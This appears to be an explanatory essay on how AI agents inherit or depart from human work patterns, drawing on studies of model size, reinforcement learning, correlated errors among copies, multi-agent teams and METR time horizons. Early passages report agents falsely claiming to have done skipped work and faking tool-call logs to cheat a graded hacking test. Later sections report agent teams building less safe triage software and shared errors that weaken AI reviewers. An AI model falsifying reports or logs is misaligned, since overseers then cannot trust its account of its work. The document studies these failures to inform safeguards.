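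This doesn't refute the reward explanation. An agent could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped half of a tedious one, and it is unclear how far OpenAI used the same remedy for GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that false reports may never have earned a reward. If the practice tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, training would have rewarded doing the work and saying so only in combination. Checking reports during training would help only if the practice tasks were long and dull enough that the agent sometimes skipped work, because otherwise there would be no false reports to catch.

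A grader that reads the log also gives agents a reason to falsify it. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation into agents that tried to cheat on a hacking test and expected the scorer to inspect their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Few office workers would think of forging a complete record of their keystrokes, so a manager who looked only for familiar human excuses could easily miss a faked log.

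## Larger models and more training

Larger models and more reinforcement learning both make agents more capable, but they should have opposite effects on how closely agents resemble people. A larger model predicts human records more accurately, including the mistakes in them, while more reinforcement learning can replace more of what the model learned from those records with behavior that earns reward. New models are often both larger and trained with more reinforcement learning, so comparing this year's agent with last year's can't show which caused a change.

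In the blocked-payment example, clerks ask purchasing to confirm the price 40% of the time overall. Suppose three in seven are careful and ask 80% of the time, while the rest are hasty and ask 10% of the time. A small model that can't tell the two kinds apart from their earlier messages does best by predicting 40% for everyone, with an average penalty of 0.67. A larger model that can tell them apart predicts 80% for careful clerks and 10% for hasty ones, which cuts the average penalty to 0.40. The larger model is therefore better at imitating both kinds of clerk. Whether an agent built on it acts like a careful clerk or a hasty one depends on its context and later training.

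### Larger models and common misconceptions

The best-known evidence that size can make a model's errors more human is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. *TruthfulQA* distinguishes two sources of false answers. One is that the model hasn't learned a task well enough from its training text, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 for 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. Larger models should make fewer errors of this kind. The other is that the false answer is likely in the training text. Better prediction of that text should make these "imitative falsehoods" more common.

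The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered, "You smash a mirror." A version with 6.7 billion answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

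Small models had an advantage in this test, because Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between written answers, so evasion can't fully explain the result. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. The researchers discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which makes that model look worse. But GPT-Neo/J, which they didn't use to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models also did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions. Imitation therefore remains the most likely explanation.

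These results are now mainly of historical interest, since most of the models were trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected a different training objective to help more than greater size, and they seem to have been right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, while the version with further training on human feedback did much better. The questions have also been public for five years, so a current model's high score may be partly due to having the answers in its training data.

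A current agent is unlikely to say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. It may still make clerks' less famous errors, because developers can deliberately correct only the errors they know about, and popular misconceptions are much easier to list than the shortcuts clerks take with old price agreements.

### Go with and without human games

Reinforcement learning can move a program far from human play, as it did in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In training, a neural network first learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators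 first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

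AlphaGo Zero also found many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own variations. This is a clear case of convergence, since the program had no human games to copy. Without AlphaGo Zero, someone watching the first AlphaGo play the same sequences would naturally have assumed that it had inherited them. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board that people usually learn as beginners, so what people find easy is not a reliable guide to what such a program will learn easily.

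DeepMind's AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi, and people building other kinds of AI took it as a model. Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, an investor's advice to founders based on an interview, cites the progress from AlphaGo to AlphaZero as a reason to invest in self-play and synthetic data.

Self-play didn't remove all weaknesses, though. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones, a plan that a human opponent would easily have noticed. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to look for one. Knowing how strong human players lose would have done little to predict it.

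### Does human data hold agents back?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalise from results like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. According to Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025), they argue that the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit".

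Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can't get far beyond people by imitating them, and that human records contain mistaken ways of thinking. An agent that had learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. If human graders score a plan by how good it looks to them, the agent also can't learn a strategy that they underrate. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. If they are right, inherited patterns will matter less as agents get more of this training.

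However, present agents still start from human data. Even AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind that Silver and Sutton use as an example, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people before generating some 100 million of its own. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) likewise writes that "a key ingredient" of recent mathematical results is that models have taken in all past work in the field.

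Measurements inside language models also suggest that later training builds on what a model learned from predicting text. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which an autoencoder trained on a base model typically also worked well on the finished assistant, so the assistant seems to use much the same concepts. Some human-like behaviour also persists when it doesn't seem to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to be worse during these episodes.

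Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says Silver's own company is trying reinforcement learning with "no pre-training" and no human data. This approach suits Go, where a program can play millions of games and the rules determine who won. An invoice agent has to understand a supplier's message and find out what a colleague agreed over the phone. It is hard to see how it could learn to do either in an environment without human language.

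Silver and Sutton may be right about where agents are heading, but their critics may also be right about the starting point. For now, human text strongly influences what an agent tries first. If the better action is rare, the agent needs a lot of practice to find it, so this influence matters for a long time.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail by making the same mistake every time or by making a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between the two changes with model size, task difficulty and length of reasoning. They ran each model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

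error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance (variance/error).

Suppose that the right payment to a supplier is $1,000 and three agents each attempt the job four times.

| Agent | Amounts paid | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
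|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 each time | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 900, 1,100, 900, 1,100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| C | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,200 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 75% |

The average squared error is 10,000 for all three agents. Agent A might be following a wrong rule, such as adding a 10% fee, and anyone who discovered the rule could predict the agent's next payment. Nobody could predict whether Agent B's next payment will be too high or too low.

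The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern also held among attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median were less consistent, although about equally successful.

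Long reasoning may be a sign of inconsistent errors rather than their cause. Every model except Sonnet 4 made slightly more consistent errors when given a larger reasoning budget. Uncertainty about a question may lead a model both to reason for longer and to answer less consistently.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better on every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

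In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes purely to copy, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If office agents are similar, a larger model trained on demonstrations would learn the clerk's aim well before it could carry out a long job without straying.

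### What error-incoherence leaves out

The measure behaves oddly when results are simply right or wrong. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error gives

p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

An agent that improves from never passing the test to passing it half the time therefore goes from 0% to 50% error-incoherence, although most people would call it more reliable. The software-repair results use a measure of this kind, summed over many tests. It is the chance that the agent would pass a test on a new attempt after just failing it. This helps someone decide whether to run the agent again, but "incoherence" is a misleading name for it.

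This may also explain some of the difference between easy and hard questions. As a model improves on hard questions, it starts to get some right part of the time, which raises the measure. On easy questions, the remaining errors may come mostly from a few questions it always gets wrong, which lowers the measure. This explanation can't easily account for the comparison of long and short attempts, since their success rates were similar.

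The same goal can also produce different results. An agent whose goal is to get a complaint marked as resolved might overwrite the purchase order in one attempt and close the ticket without paying in the next. The measure would count this difference as variance, even though the agent pursued the same wrong goal both times.

The study also provides little evidence about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Their results therefore don't rule out the unfinished work and false reports that poor graders may encourage.

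The results also don't show whether the errors were the kind people make. Bias could come from a misconception that many people share, as in TruthfulQA, or from a rule that only a machine would follow. Variance could also be inherited, since a model that has learned from clerks who ask purchasing 40% of the time will also ask in only some attempts. The closest thing to a human comparison is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But the survey measured impressions, and people may find behaviour incoherent simply because they don't understand it.

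### New mathematics by old and new methods

Mathematics is a good place to look for methods that differ from human ones, because a proof can be correct without resembling anything people have written. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems believed to have no fast solution.

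The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz writes that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code in this sense rewrites information as a longer string so that a few random checks can reveal errors. The AI's code was not one of the standard ones that researchers in the field have long used. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. If so, the case would resemble the two-action test with the food box, because the AI would have reached the same result by a different route from the one a specialist expected.

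In another example, Aaronson describes a faster method of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) that uses a completely different approach from earlier methods. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that people had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions by the kind of formula they needed. The proof avoids defining them at all.

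Other results depend more visibly on human methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer comments that he found a favourite trick of his, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. The trick is to replace a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. He also called the solutions "deeply creative", so reusing a person's method doesn't rule out originality.

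The release also included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, weeks before a proof of the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues rate its originality as low because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Separately, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the Euler equations for fluids, achieved with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

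During the summer, people had wondered whether AI was mainly good at one kind of mathematical result. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) grouped the advances up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, considered whether models were especially good at counterexamples, but pointed out that they could prove difficult statements too.

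Later figures don't support the idea that AI has a special talent for counterexamples. Counterexamples make up 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the problems people had resolved over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both groups.

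This similarity is weak evidence that AI and people use the same methods. The only way to settle a false conjecture is to disprove it, so two solvers with entirely different methods would produce the same share of disproofs if they worked on the same problems. The counts don't conflict with Moshkovitz's comment, because they describe the kind of answer found and the comment is about how the proof works.

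It is also hard to know how the AI arrived at its proofs. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The rest are finished products that, like a clerk's letter to a supplier, show little of the false starts. The published proofs may also make the model's methods look better than they are, since it solved only 372 of the about 4,000 problems it attempted.

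The examples show that models can go beyond the methods in their records while still relying heavily on them. They don't show what made this possible. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model behind the Unique Games proof to combine known steps in a new way, or a large enough base model may already have been able to. OpenAI would have to test earlier versions of the model on the same problem to find out.

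### Measuring likeness as models grow

None of the experiments described so far measured how closely office agents resemble people across model sizes and stages of reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA compared models of different sizes but did not vary reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues tested an agent before and after reinforcement learning, but only at one size, and they did not have people do the same repairs. Hägele and colleagues compared model sizes but did not record which mistakes people make. Marks and colleagues suggest further work on how their persona account depends on scale and training.

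A suitable experiment would take models of at least three sizes from one family, train them with identical reinforcement learning, and save versions of each before, during and after training. For each version, researchers would test whether people's mistakes on the same tasks help predict the agent's mistakes after accounting for task difficulty.

If the two effects work as expected, people's mistakes should predict those of the larger models best before reinforcement learning. This predictive advantage should then shrink for mistakes that reduce reward and persist for those that don't affect the score. It might also grow during training. If it still grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with records in which people made different mistakes, that would point to convergence rather than inheritance.

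## Many copies working at once

A company can also scale up an agent by running more copies of it. The copies differ only in what they read on the job and in the randomness in each step, so a habit that does little harm in one worker can do a lot of harm when a thousand copies share it.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 workers each handle one invoice a day and get it wrong 1% of the time. They average 10 errors a day in total, whether they are people or copies. How much that number varies from day to day depends on how often they fail together.

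If N workers have an error rate of p, each worker adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of workers adds ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two workers' errors. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum:

√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

With independent errors, the standard deviation is √9.9, or about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 300.7 and the standard deviation is about 55. Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number of workers, which is the number of independent workers whose error rate would vary equally.

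| Correlation | Standard deviation of daily errors | Effective number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 |

An average of 10 errors a day with a standard deviation of 55 means that most days have few errors and a few days have very many. For example, the copies might make no errors on 30 days out of 31 and about 307 on the remaining day. If every copy accepts prices from old messages, a wrong price list from one large supplier could cause all of those errors, whereas one clerk with the same habit would make one wrong payment.

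If every error costs the same, the clerks and the copies lose the same amount on average. The spread of errors matters when losses grow faster than the number of errors. A company that can correct 50 wrong payments a day would keep up with the clerks' errors all year, but not with the copies' errors on their worst day. Clustering also has an advantage, because 307 identical errors are easier to notice than ten different ones, and a single fix can stop every copy from repeating them.

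### When a sensible choice causes a queue

A shared habit can cause trouble even when it isn't a mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. All 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose A. The agents could see how many requests each server had received, so the ten that A had rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The copies finished only eight jobs in the first two rounds, while a good split between the servers would have finished all 16.

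Any one agent is right to prefer the larger server, but problems arise when all the agents reason the same way from the same information. In a later test with nine jobs left, groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that server A had recovered from a failure, and all nine agents chose it in all 24 groups. Each had a 6 in 9 chance of success, while an agent that switched to the idle server would certainly have succeeded.

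The researchers also gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests better and completed more jobs when the agents in a group had different numbers instead of the same one. Small differences in context can therefore make some copies act differently.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.3 was an assumption. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured error correlation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using four small models that chose between a true answer and a common misconception or other false answer. Errors correlated at about 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Running 40 copies instead of five did not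 change accuracy.

Some of this correlation comes from the questions, because people also get the same hard ones wrong. Some comes from later training. In one family of models, training on the answers that raters preferred raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A mistake shared by all copies may therefore have little to do with human work records, although learning to predict text also teaches models common human errors.

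Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

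Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Good recruiters would also reject some of the same weak applicants, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

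Accurate models agree more simply because they are both right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a score of the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

In the simplest version of the measure, two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently would both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. If they matched 91% of the time, their agreement would exceed chance by 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, for a score of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model tends to give. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

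The cause is still unclear. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. The best models may also fail mostly where the answer key is wrong, in which case some of their shared "errors" would be correct answers.

Comparing models in pairs may understate the risk that they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so no vote among them could produce the right answer to those problems. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

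These studies measured answers to the same questions, but copies in an office usually handle different invoices. Their errors correlate only if the invoices share something that triggers the mistake. The correlation in ordinary office work could therefore be far below 0.68. In a workforce of 1,000, though, even a correlation of 0.01 would make the standard deviation of the total number of errors more than three times what it would be if errors were independent.

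### Who checks the whole job?

Copies that divide a job can also fail in a way that none of them would alone. In one version of this, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. In the classic 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency in groups of two, three and six people, including the supposed victim. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the effect as people responding more slowly and less often when there are more bystanders.

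Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for something similar in agents. They asked either a single agent or a manager agent with eight coders to write software that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose a compromise because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

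Teams generally chose a less safe option than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

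To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and note whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they account for 84% of it.

This is good evidence that the teams failed partly because nobody took charge of the whole system, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers randomised the team structures but not the behaviours. The model reading the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its notes, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that estimate was statistically uncertain.

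The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows average gains in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for making the whole system safe, with the authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this role helped mainly because it got someone to test the system and fix it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, had little effect on testing or fixing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

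Reviews by special reviewers, fellow coders or the manager didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder personally responsible for safety or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably help either.

### Is diffusion of responsibility inherited?

Agents could have learned this behaviour from people, since human work records surely include many cases of engineers noticing a fault in a colleague's component and leaving it alone. But the team's structure could produce the same result in any worker. Each coder received one of eight modules and might never have run the whole program, so a human contractor with the same assignment might not have seen a missed patient either. Training could also contribute, since developers reward agents for following instructions closely, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying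 within an assigned task is often sensible.

Diffusion of responsibility can occur even when everyone knows about the problem, as the "volunteer's dilemma" in game theory shows. Each of n workers gains b if at least one of them acts, but any worker who acts loses c. Let x be the probability that a given worker doesn't act. If all workers follow the same strategy, they settle where acting and waiting are equally good, so c = bxⁿ⁻¹. If c is a fifth of b, each worker fails to act 20% of the time in a group of two and 82% of the time in a group of nine. The chance that nobody acts rises from 4% to 16%. The model doesn't require the workers to be human or to have learned from human data, so it could also apply to agents, for which c might be the risk of running out of time for their own tasks.

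Experiments testing for human group effects in models are inconclusive. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports worse reasoning in groups of models, but reversing the order of the other members in the prompt changed accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. That looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than a sense of shared duty. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and its bystander test is still to come. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most reported group effects in models disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

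A better test would show every agent the complete program and its failures, and vary only the team size. If agents still intervened less in larger teams, hidden information couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then repeat the test with a model trained on records of people who fix each other's faults. Until then, the division of work is the simpler explanation for most of the sepsis result, though inheritance may contribute.

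### Agents with different users

Coordination is harder when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

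Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every size, which suggests that the teams struggled partly because nobody was setting priorities.

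In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients when the calendar was full. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. In 80% of the Opus 5 team's failures where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them by the end, so missing information usually wasn't the reason. Opus 5 teams did worse when agents could send messages. A clear procedure raised success to 95.3% by telling agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

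In a third setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but in a third to a half of cases the request wasn't in the context of the agent that placed the order. The software delivered messages separately, so an agent could place the order before reading them.

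The researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 with different changes. The agents honoured the request in 46% of reruns with no change, and in 47% when only a lead agent could check out. This rose to 73% when the agent could not check out until it had read its messages. The software was a large part of the problem here, though a person might also order dinner without checking the group chat.

Neither study had human teams do the same tasks, so their results don't show whether people would have coordinated better. The coordinator also received every user's request directly, an advantage no manager of a human team has.

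### Safeguards that copies can and can't share

In Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that many lessons of human management also apply to agents, including assigning work clearly and sharing information well. The team experiments partly support this. A named lead, a written safety standard, ranked priorities and a rule about reading messages each helped in at least one setting. These safeguards change what a worker knows or has the authority to do, so they can work even if all the workers are identical. But they still have to fit the problem. Naming a lead, for example, did not improve the shared orders.

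Other safeguards depend on workers making different mistakes. Many companies require a second person to approve a payment, for instance. Suppose that an agent and its reviewer each accept 10% of bad invoices. The share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If an agent and its reviewer each err on 10% of tasks, both err on 1% of tasks when their errors are independent and on 4.2% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. A reviewer that always makes the same mistakes as the agent would catch none of them.

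Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps only a little, and the reviewer's own accuracy often matters more. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

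Voting has the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People aren't fully independent either. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth about four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. But Kohli draws each person's answer separately from the pooled responses, so the estimate leaves out anything real colleagues have in common, such as a training course.

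Staff changes also protect a human office. A clerk who covers for a colleague on holiday may notice the colleague's bad habit, but a fresh copy of an agent probably has the same habit as the copy it replaces. A company also rarely replaces all its clerks overnight, whereas a model update can change every copy at once. Updating a few copies first would restore some of this protection.

Developers can deliberately vary the copies. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The ten were still worth only about two independent forecasters. A human reviewer would probably add more than another copy, except where the agent inherited its mistake from people. If clerks and agents both trust prices in old messages, a simple program that compares each payment with the purchase order may be a better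 check than a clerk or another agent.

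## Predicting where and how an agent will fail

To choose sensible safeguards, a company needs to know which jobs its agent is likely to fail at and how. If agents struggle with the same jobs as people, the company could predict many failures from the records it already has of people's work. The simplest measure of difficulty in those records is how long a job takes a person.

### Human working time as a predictor

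The research group METR based its 50% time horizon on this idea. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the measure as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run.

METR calculates a horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled people do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
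2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve of the form log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β).

An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had an even chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few trial runs on a company's own tasks may therefore predict failures better than the length of those tasks does.

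The timings also come from people who were new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn what an experienced employee already knows. A clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for years might clear a blocked payment in 20 minutes, while a newcomer would need an hour. On METR's scale, clearing the payment is closer to a one-hour task.

### Time horizons in 2026

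Horizons have grown so quickly that a figure from the start of the year is already of little use. In January, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

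METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can finish, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would make it about ten times longer each year.

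The exact values are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite used before the November update were 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. When it introduced this suite in January, METR (2026) had also measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it estimated the rest.

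*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore probably reliable enough for forecasting next year's agents, but the difference between a 10-hour and a 15-hour horizon shouldn't carry much weight in deciding whether to give an agent a particular eight-hour job.

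### A constant chance of failure

A company usually wants an agent to succeed far more than half the time, so it needs to know how the success rate changes as tasks get shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person.

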